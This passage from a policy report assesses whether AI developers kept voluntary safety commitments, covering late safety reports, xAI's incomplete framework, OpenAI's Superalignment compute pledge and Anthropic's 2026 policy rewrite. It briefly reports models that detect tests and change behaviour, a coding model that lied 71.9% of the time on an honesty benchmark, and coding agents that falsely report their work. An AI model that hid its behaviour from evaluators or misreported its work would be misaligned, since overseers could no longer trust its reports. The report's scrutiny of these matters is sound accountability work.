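Scorers also have to decide what to do when a company rewrites a promise. If they compare conduct only with the current text, a company can improve its score by promising less. The institute avoids this by treating a weakened promise as a fault. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The changes to the pledges are better evidence of that erosion than the grades are. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but part of the drop may come from two indicators the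 institute had added since the previous edition, on safety incidents and military use.

Even a broad method misses what a company hasn't disclosed. OpenAI received its best grades for information sharing and came first in risk assessment because of its wide range of tests and work with outside testers. The Hugging Face break-in happened the month after the institute stopped collecting evidence, and the graders could not have known about the gap in OpenAI's monitoring or the warning signs in May.

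### How far the scorings agree

Only four companies appear in both rankings. Wang and colleagues ranked them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, while the institute put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, with the other two in the same order. This similarity could easily be chance. Four companies can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those match a given order exactly or differ from it by one swap of neighbours, so two random rankings would agree at least this well one time in six.

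The swap comes from one White House commitment, which concerns using AI to help with society's greatest challenges and teaching people about AI. OpenAI got two of the three points for it, with a project for cancer patients and training for teachers, and Anthropic got none. These activities are worthwhile but have little to do with whether a model is dangerous. Without that commitment, Anthropic has 24 of 27 points and OpenAI has 23, and the four companies rank in the same order as in the index.

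The two assessments differ much more in their scores than in how they rank the companies. OpenAI's 83% is a good mark, while a C is mediocre. The institute's experts judged how well a company did something, while Wang and colleagues mostly checked whether it had published adequate evidence of doing it, so a company could pass many of their 30 indicators with fairly ordinary work. The two bodies of evidence are also about 17 months apart.

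The Foundation Model Transparency Index also scores developers regularly, but only on openness, whether or not they have promised any. According to Wang and colleagues, its 100 indicators cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model's abilities and risks, and its use in society. The index isn't an independent check on the White House scores, because Wang and colleagues modelled their method on it and two of them, Klyman and Bommasani, helped to create it.

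Wang and colleagues note that scorings of this kind almost always find large differences between companies, and that all of them lack information about what happens inside the companies. Agreement between scorings is therefore decent evidence about which companies disclose more, but weaker evidence about which are safer, since most of the scorings are missing the same information.

### What the scores can say about commercial pressure

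The White House scores suggest that companies publish more readily when it helps them sell. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since such descriptions also advertise the models. Only five reported safety tests for severe risks such as help with weapons.

That pattern doesn't show that competition made anyone cut back on testing. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published safety results, but these didn't include the tests for severe risks that the researchers required. A company with a weaker model may also see less reason to test whether it could help with biological weapons.

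OpenAI and Anthropic scored highest, even though they compete directly and depend on their models for revenue. Apple, which earns most of its money from phones, scored lowest. This is the opposite of what we would expect if commercial pressure were the main cause of low scores. However, the two AI companies may score well because they have large safety teams and many critics, or because business customers want to see the paperwork. These influences could easily hide the effect of competition, so the ranking doesn't rule out commercial pressure as the main cause.

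The scores also don't establish whether signing changed what companies did. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the promises better. If so, those companies would have scored high anyway. Measuring the effect of a promise would require knowing what each company did before it signed, which the scores don't include.

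The Future of Life Institute hopes that its grades will change companies' incentives. In its two-page summary of the index, the institute argues that competition may reward profit over safety, and that public grades can counter this by putting companies' reputations at stake. The idea is reasonable, and there is slight evidence that companies care. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the institute's questionnaire for the first time in the previous edition, though doing so is a very small sacrifice compared with delaying a model.

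Outside scorers can put pressure on companies only through their reputations. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a theory in which accountability has three parts: others can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. A scorecard helps with the first part and, if the company replies, a little with the second. Rost contrasts several AI arrangements with the US regulator of medical devices, which can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. Based on his own ratings of six cases, he also hypothesises that disclosure will help less as AI systems become harder for their overseers to evaluate, since recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour.

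Scores could provide better evidence of commercial pressure if researchers tracked one precise promise over time. For instance, they might record how many days of outside testing each model received and check whether the number fell when a rival was about to launch. A twice-yearly index is too infrequent for this, because the leading companies now release new models within weeks of one another.

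## Promised tests, reports and resources that came late or not at all

Individual cases show when a promise fell due and what the company said when it missed it, which an average score doesn't. Most cases are judged to be a breach, a delay or a dispute about wording. A breach means the company failed to do what a promise in force required. A delay means it delivered, but after the due date or after the point when delivery would have been most useful. In a dispute about wording, the answer depends on how one reads a term such as "frontier" or "release".

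### Gemini 2.5 Pro

In July 2023, Google promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", in the words of the White House text. A model was in scope if it was more powerful overall than anything already released. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so the model was probably in scope by the company's own account.

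Google published no safety report that day. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that the launch announcement didn't contain the word "safety". On 2 April a Google spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. The card had only a brief section on safety tests, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with detailed results. According to TIME magazine, Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking but was not yet dangerous.

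The White House text set no deadline for these reports, so Google did not miss one. But the companies had acknowledged in the same text that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. People used Google's most advanced model for three weeks without that information, so the delay defeated much of the purpose of the promise. Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

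In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

The parliamentarians also objected to Google's silence about outside testing. In the eighth paragraph of the Seoul text, companies promise to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders help assess their models. Google's April update mentioned outside testers without naming them, and the company had not answered reporters who asked whether the UK's AI Security Institute was one of them. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* concluded that, by reporting late, Google had violated the "spirit" of the first paragraph, on assessing risks. In its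 background notes to the letter, PauseAI called the silence about governments an explicit violation of the eighth paragraph.

About five months late, and in reply to TIME, Google said that the testers included the companies Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It had also given the model to the UK institute, but only after the March release. PauseAI's stricter verdict was fair while Google was refusing to answer, but "delay" describes the outcome better. Giving the institute the model after launch did not itself break the Seoul promise, which requires companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

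It is still unclear why the report was late. Bankston suggested that Google either hadn't finished its tests or had adopted a policy of withholding results until all users had the model. Competition could explain why Google launched the model before the report was ready, and Google wrote that it wanted the model in more people's hands "asap". But if the tests were finished, as Google says, writing them up should have taken days, so Google could presumably have published a few pages of results at launch.

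In the April version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google also promised to publish extra reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". The document of 28 April may have been the first of these. By 9 May, Google had replaced that sentence in the card's introduction with a statement that it might update model cards "from time-to-time". A longer report on the model appeared in late June, about three months after the launch.

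### Whether an experimental launch is a release

Google's main defence was that the March version was only "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who leads product work on Gemini, said in April that experimental launches let the company release a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. She said Google would publish a model card when the model was ready for its production launch.

This argument has some merit. A model that is still being tested may change every week, and a report on a version that no longer exists is of little use. If Google had given the model to 500 invited testers, few people would have called that a public release.

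But days before Doshi's explanation, Google had given the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. PauseAI says the "preview" version available by 16 April was essentially the same as the experimental one, so the results of tests done before March would still have applied. The White House text refers to "public releases" and makes no exception for trials, so it covers a model that anyone can use, even if the company calls it experimental.

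The Seoul text is less clear because it refers to "deploying" a model without defining the word. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. Outsiders could easily check whether a model met that definition, and a company couldn't avoid it by choosing a different label. The definition would also cover small public trials, but a company could publish a short provisional report for those and a full one later.

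The proposed definition does not cover internal use. A company could also publish a report on launch day after testing the model badly. The date of a report matters mainly because it is one of the few signs outsiders have of whether the company tested the model before release.

Google tied its detailed technical report to the "general availability" of the Gemini 2.5 models, a date that Google chooses. Under such a policy, a company can also postpone its fuller report without missing a deadline by labeling a popular model a preview for months.

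### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". The company argued that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini two days after GPT-4.1, so they were not yet public when OpenAI made its decision. OpenAI's argument still holds because Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available and was by many accounts the best model in the world. GPT-4.1 almost certainly did not surpass Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the White House promise did not apply.

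The Seoul definition is broader because it includes models that match the most advanced ones. Willison (2025) reports in *GPT-4.1* that the model scored higher on coding benchmarks than OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. That supports calling it a frontier model in coding, but the Seoul definition concerns models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. OpenAI has the better case in this dispute about wording.

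Releasing GPT-4.1 without a report was still poor safety practice. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, which the company judged low enough for release. GPT-4.1 was more capable, and without a report nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether those risks had grown. If only the strongest models need reports, a company can release a model stronger than everything from the previous year without publishing any tests, as long as a slightly better one is already available.

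That spring, OpenAI published a safety report for o3 and o4-mini within a day of releasing them. But when it launched in February Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, it took 22 days to publish the safety report, according to TIME. Google took just as long with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI said it had tested Deep Research rigorously before release.

### Grok 4 and xAI's framework

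xAI never signed the White House commitments, but in Seoul it affirmed that it would publicly report what its models can do and where their limits lie. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and did not answer questions about whether one existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

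Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". He works for a competitor, but it was reasonable of him to ask which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. After the launch, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said it had changed the model's instructions to deal with this and published the details.

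TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had not yet released any safety report for Grok 4. xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August, so either TIME missed it or xAI published it after that date. Even if xAI published the card on 20 August, it came about six weeks after the model, a longer delay than Google's. xAI gave no explanation at the time.

The company's safety framework is a clearer case because it was due before the February 2025 summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* repeated that deadline. On 10 February, as the summit opened, xAI (2025) published an eight-page draft. It applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not cover any model that people could use at the time.

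The draft also lacked the risk thresholds that the Seoul text required. xAI wrote "X%" for each one and gave an example figure, which was 15% for a test of practical virology. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test and the best language models 35.4%, so a limit of 15% would have been strict. But xAI hadn't adopted that limit, and said it would set the thresholds in a future version. A company can't use blank limits to decide when to stop a release, so xAI breached the Seoul promise even though it published a document on time.

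xAI also said that it planned to release an updated version "within three months", which meant by 10 May. On 20 February, xAI (2025) published a second draft with the same sentence. It missed the May date, as the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The updated framework from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days late. Counting three months from the second draft instead would make it 92 days late.

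xAI's August framework barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for The Midas Project. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

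It is true that a programmer rarely asks a coding model for the kind of statement that MASK tests. But coding models carry out long tasks with little supervision, so a false report of what they have done can be more harmful than a false answer in a chat. If xAI wanted an exemption for coding models, it should have written one into the framework before the release. Gallagher has the stronger case that this was a breach. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the comparison makes sense only if it is the rate of lying.)

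### Early access for the UK's AI institute

The promise to give the British government early access to models is much harder to assess. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to allow testing of their systems before deployment. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) pre-deployment access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

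A company that launches nothing in six months has had no chance to break such a promise, but this is a weak excuse for the industry as a whole because Anthropic released Claude 3 and Meta released Llama 3 in the spring of 2024. The vagueness of "access" matters more. A company might give testers an ordinary customer account the day before launch, or a month with a version that has no safeguards. Only the second would let the institute find serious problems in time for the company to fix them.

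Computer Weekly asked the British government about the missing access and whether voluntary promises were enough. The government replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves", which did not answer the question about access. If Politico's report was correct, three companies had failed to keep the agreement by April 2024, but a single press report about loosely described terms isn't enough to confirm a breach.

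Google had given the institute access to earlier generations of Gemini, but the institute got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did. Testers can still find flaws after a launch, but they can no longer prevent the company from releasing a model with those flaws.

The White House text also called for companies to give "significant attention" to a model's ability to copy itself. A year later, Microsoft and Meta did not appear to run such tests, according to Transformer. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which might be an early sign of the ability to self-replicate. That is a sensible related test, but a model that is bad at attacking other systems could still copy itself to a rented server. Meta's models may also have been out of scope, in which case Meta had not promised to run the test.

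### DeepSeek V3.2 and what silence means

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 and says the model is only slightly behind the best American ones. Anyone can download its weights, so DeepSeek cannot withdraw it if someone discovers a dangerous ability. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's system card.

DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results. Google says it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before launch, and Hendrycks says the same of Grok 4, but neither Google nor xAI published results at the time. A company might keep results private because they are embarrassing, because they describe how to misuse the model, or because nobody asked for them.

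Silence is still some evidence, and its strength depends on how often a company that had run tests would mention them. Suppose that before reading the card, one thought it equally likely that DeepSeek had or hadn't tested the model. If a developer that tests its models mentions this 70% of the time, the chance that DeepSeek tested V3.2 falls, given its silence, to

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 23%

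If such a developer mentions its tests only 20% of the time, the result is about 44%, and we learn very little from its silence. These figures are invented, but the lower rate may be closer to the truth for China. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), publishing safety information is much less common in Chinese corporate culture, and companies there rely less on voluntary rules because China already regulates advanced AI.

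DeepSeek signed neither the White House commitments nor the original Seoul ones. But in December 2024 it was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed a Chinese industry alliance's safety commitments, which included safety testing. DeepSeek failed to disclose any testing, but the system card isn't enough to tell whether it broke that commitment.

According to Transformer, V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But a developer needs tests to find out when its models become dangerous, and if it releases the weights publicly, it can't wait until after the launch to run them.

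### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over four years. Compute means computing power, a scarce resource in AI research.

Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to getting 20%. Altman responded to Leike's departure by agreeing that the company had a lot more to do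 and saying it was committed to doing it, but he gave no figure for the team's computing power.

It is hard to check the pledge even now, because its wording leaves three things open:

1. OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023, or whether that included capacity it had ordered but not received.
2. It did not give a schedule. It could have supplied the same amount every year or left most of it to the fourth year.
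3. It did not define which work counted. The announcement said that many teams would contribute, so OpenAI could count computing power that Superalignment never used.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it was a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 and would not grow with the company. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, and so owed 20. If it used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 750 over four years, and the promised 20 would be less than 3% of that. These numbers are invented, but under any realistic growth, a fifth of the fixed amount would be much less than a fifth of the company's growing resources.

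OpenAI could argue that it had until July 2027 to deliver, but after dissolving the team it needed to explain who would use the rest of the computing power. A general commitment to safety doesn't explain that. Leike's account and the press report make a breach likely, but only OpenAI has the records that could settle it. Competition is a plausible motive, because OpenAI couldn't use the same chips for this research and for building or running products. Leike's remark about products supports that explanation, although he didn't say that OpenAI was reacting to particular rivals.

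### Promises kept on time

A list of broken promises doesn't show how many promises companies kept. The Seoul frameworks give some indication, because all 16 original signatories had the same task and deadline. By March 2025, nine had published a finished framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had a draft, and the other six were not on METR's list of published policies.

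The Midas Project (2025) was more critical, finding that most signatories, including Meta, had not fully kept the same promise. The two findings are compatible because METR listed which documents existed, while The Midas Project also looked at their contents. A company could publish its framework on time and still leave out a required element.

The record on the White House commitments is similar. Zach Stein-Perlman, the independent researcher, thought in 2024 that most companies were technically keeping most of them, though often in a weak form. So companies more often delivered late, or delivered less than the promise suggested, than failed to deliver at all.

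### Releases in 2026

The same companies have become better at publishing safety documents. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card in February 2026. OpenAI has published safety reports for its new models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, although critics allege that it did not apply the safeguards its framework required for that model. xAI has replaced its framework twice, and the current version (xAI, 2026) took effect on 30 June. The first replacement (xAI, 2025) was written to comply with a new California law on frontier AI, so some of this improvement is no longer voluntary.

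Disagreements in 2026 have been more about whether a report covers the model people are using. On 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promised in its framework to run new evaluations for any update with "a material increase in performance", and a score that more than doubles seems clearly to qualify.

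Google first told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further safety tests and found the model safe to launch. When Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on this new model. That inference is plausible but unconfirmed, because longer reasoning can also raise a model's score considerably.

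If Google did run the extra tests, it kept its promise, since the quoted passage requires evaluations but does not mention publishing them. If Gallagher is right about the model, users had it for seven days before its card appeared, fewer than the 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google's first answer was misleading. The Midas Project looks specifically for violations, so its cases aren't evidence of how often the companies now publish on time.

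| Promise | Due | Delivered | Company's reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro | No date set; launch on 25 March 2025 | Short card on 16 April, test results on 28 April | It is fulfilling its commitments | Delay |
| Google: explain outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro | No date set | August 2025, in reply to TIME | Same as above | Delay |
| OpenAI: safety report for Deep Research | No date set; launch in February 2025 | 22 days after launch | It had tested the tool rigorously | Delay |
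| OpenAI: safety report for GPT-4.1 | No date set; launch on 14 April 2025 | Declined to publish one | "Not a frontier model" | Dispute about wording, probably no breach |
| OpenAI: safety report for o3 and o4-mini | No date set; launch on 16 April 2025 | Within a day | None needed | Kept |
| xAI: safety report for Grok 4 | No date set; launch in July 2025 | Card dated 20 August 2025 | No answer to Fortune; an adviser said xAI had run tests | Delay |
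| xAI: safety framework promised in Seoul | February 2025 | Draft on 10 February, fuller version on 20 August | It had labelled the first version a draft | Breach |
| xAI: updated framework | 10 May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | No explanation found | Delay of 102 days |
| xAI: no release above 50% lying on MASK | From 20 August 2025 | Released a model at 71.9% about a week later | The limit did not apply to a coding model | Probable breach |
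| Nine other Seoul signatories: safety frameworks | February 2025 | Published by March 2025 | None needed | Kept, though some were incomplete |
| Four developers: early access for the UK's institute | Before deployment | Three had not given it by April 2024 | No company reply found | Reported breach, unclear terms |
| Meta: attention to self-replication in testing | For models in scope | No specific test by mid-2024 | It tests for autonomous cyberattacks | Dispute about wording |
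| DeepSeek: safety testing, under a Chinese pledge | No date set; V3.2 launched in December 2025 | No tests mentioned in the system card | No reply found | Unproven |
| OpenAI: 20% of secured compute for Superalignment | July 2027 | Far less by May 2024, according to press sources | More to do, and committed to doing it | Probable breach, hard to check |
| Google: new evaluations for the updated Deep Think | With the update on 12 February 2026 | Google says it ran them | Existing tests applied, and extra ones found the model safe | Dispute about wording |

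## Changing a promise because rivals have not made it

A company that cannot keep a promise, or no longer wants to, can revise it before breaking it. The company can then do what the old version prohibited without breaking the new one. Every safety framework needs some room for revision, because companies write the rules years before they build the models.

A company that may rewrite its promise is still committed to it as long as rewriting it would cost more than keeping it. Suppose that rewriting a promise would lose a company the trust of staff, customers and governments, at a cost equivalent to $500 million. The company will accept a delay that costs $200 million, but it will probably rewrite the promise if the delay would cost $2 billion. Such promises therefore tend to fail when keeping them requires a large sacrifice, which is a serious weakness in a policy about catastrophes.

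### Four tests for a fair revision

Four tests help to separate an honest change of mind from an escape:

1. Notice. Did the public learn of the change while the old rule still applied, with enough time to object?
2. Reasons. Did the company publish its reasons, in enough detail for outsiders to check them?
3. Timing. Was the company about to build or release a model that would have triggered the old rule?
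4. Approval. Who had to agree, and did any of them have nothing to gain from the change?

The tests matter mostly for revisions that weaken a promise. The most important example came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced almost all of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of the policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves. Each level required one set of safeguards for possessing a model, mainly to prevent theft, and another for deploying it. Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing the training of stronger models, or delaying their release, whenever it could not yet provide the safeguards their level required.

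Anthropic planned to test models each time their effective compute, a measure of training that also counts better methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to make the tests trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level. If the danger began at 600 units, the tests would trigger at 100. A model that narrowly passed at 99 units would face its next test at 396, still below the danger. When a test triggered, the policy set out what to do:

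1. If the safeguards for possessing a model at the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training.
2. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
3. If the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests and update the policy before continuing.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its safeguards in place.
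5. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would not measure its models' risk against other companies' models, because that could lead to a "race to the bottom". The policy allowed for a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, described the policy as one the company was "unilaterally adopting".

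By May 2025 the policy had become more flexible. If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those also failed, it would withdraw the model or, for a security problem, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

This version also had a footnote, omitted from many accounts of the later change, under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. This exception therefore predates the 2026 rewrite by at least nine months.

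### What replaced it in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, lists what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In place of the old pause rule, the company publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months.

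| Situation | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind | Pause training until they are ready | Equivalent interim measures, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights | Explain the risk and the reasons for continuing; delay in two scenarios |
| Anthropic can't tell whether a model is dangerous | Pause and analyse if a test triggers | Act as if the model had crossed the threshold | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide |
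| A rival has weaker safeguards | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its own safeguards | Ends the duty to delay in most cases |
| Notice of changes | Before they apply | Before they apply | On or before the day they apply |

Anthropic still promises a delay in two scenarios, both involving a "highly capable" model. In February the company defined this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

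1. Anthropic is ahead. It has such a model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. The competitors are careful. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument itself. Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

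In a third scenario, a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

Neither duty to delay applies when Anthropic is roughly level with a careless rival, which is when a race is most dangerous. They also don't apply when the evidence is unclear. In 2025, Anthropic had to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. Now somebody has to show that the conditions for a delay exist, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information needed.

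Anthropic says that, whatever its rivals do, it will keep its ASL-3 safeguards, or better ones, for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. If it justifies going ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks anyway, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trust is an outside body that Anthropic otherwise only consults on changes to the policy.

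In April 2026, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Anthropic did pause some work later in 2026, but this wording leaves the decision to the company. The two scenarios for a mandatory delay are the same as in February.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, summarising TIME, says Anthropic's old promise was never to train a system without guaranteeing beforehand that the safety measures were adequate. Futurism also writes of a guarantee. The 2023 text was less absolute, since Anthropic could train up to the test threshold and its security only had to make theft by criminals unlikely. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, more accurately describes a commitment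 to pause if Anthropic couldn't implement adequate safeguards before the next level.

Slashdot also writes that the new policy commits Anthropic to matching or surpassing competitors' safety efforts, but this is a firm duty only in the second scenario. Semafor reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause, which is true of the general pledge but omits the two narrower ones. Saying that Anthropic will delay only when it is ahead omits the case where competitors are careful.

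### How version 3.0 does on the tests

Anthropic announced version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026, the day it took effect. The previous version required the company to publish changes before they took effect, so Anthropic met that rule by hours, if at all. The new version allows the company to publish changes on the day they take effect.

Anthropic did much better at explaining its reasons. Its long explanation (Anthropic, 2026) admits several failures. The company had hoped that its danger thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the science of testing was too weak. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was too worrying to ignore but didn't prove a serious danger. A long laboratory study didn't settle the matter, partly because better models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile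 to regulation, and said that some safeguards were beyond what any company could achieve alone. For example, it cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

These reasons are specific enough to argue with. For instance, uncertainty about a model's abilities doesn't by itself justify dropping the pause, because the 2025 policy already dealt with uncertainty by assuming the worst. Anthropic says it took this precautionary approach in practice.

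Anthropic rewrote its policy because it expected the old rules to constrain later models, though they probably weren't about to stop Claude Opus 4.6. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own, and Anthropic published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6 anyway. The company also wrote that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels, where it thought the required safeguards might be impossible.

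A smaller revision looks worse because of its timing. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. It activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but the argument would be much easier to trust if the company had made it a year before the standard applied.

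In July 2026, Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research, which the February text ties to the definition of a "highly capable" model. Under the revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic reasonably explains this as an attempt to detect runaway progress, but the delay commitments take effect later than they would if the speedup from AI counted on its own.

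The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Slashdot, again following TIME, reports that Amodei and the board approved version 3.0 unanimously. This procedure stops an executive from quietly waiving a rule just before a launch. But nobody outside the company had a vote, and the trust did not have to approve the removal of the old rule or the rule that replaced it.

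When Anthropic adopted the new policy, it was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Press reports found no clear link between the two. The policy covers catastrophic risks, and a separate document sets other limits on use, so removing the pause rule wouldn't have settled the dispute.

Anthropic changed its promise openly and through its own procedure, so this was a revision. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely nevertheless believe it broke its commitments. They have a point about the 2023 version, which said to expect mostly incremental updates and described a large loosening only as a response to an emergency. Anthropic did not claim there was an emergency, and it wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful company stops while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". Anyone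 who had relied on the 2023 promise could reasonably feel misled, although the 2025 footnote had given careful readers some warning.

### Kaplan's argument for the change

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted by Futurism). He didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Together with the introduction to version 3.0, his remarks amount to an argument with three premises: rivals will not stop, a lone pause does not reduce the total risk, and a careful company at the frontier does good that it could not do if it fell behind.

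The claim that rivals won't stop has some support. Semafor notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation. One objection is that this belief is self-fulfilling, since each company continues because it expects the others to. Rivals have also followed Anthropic before. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy.

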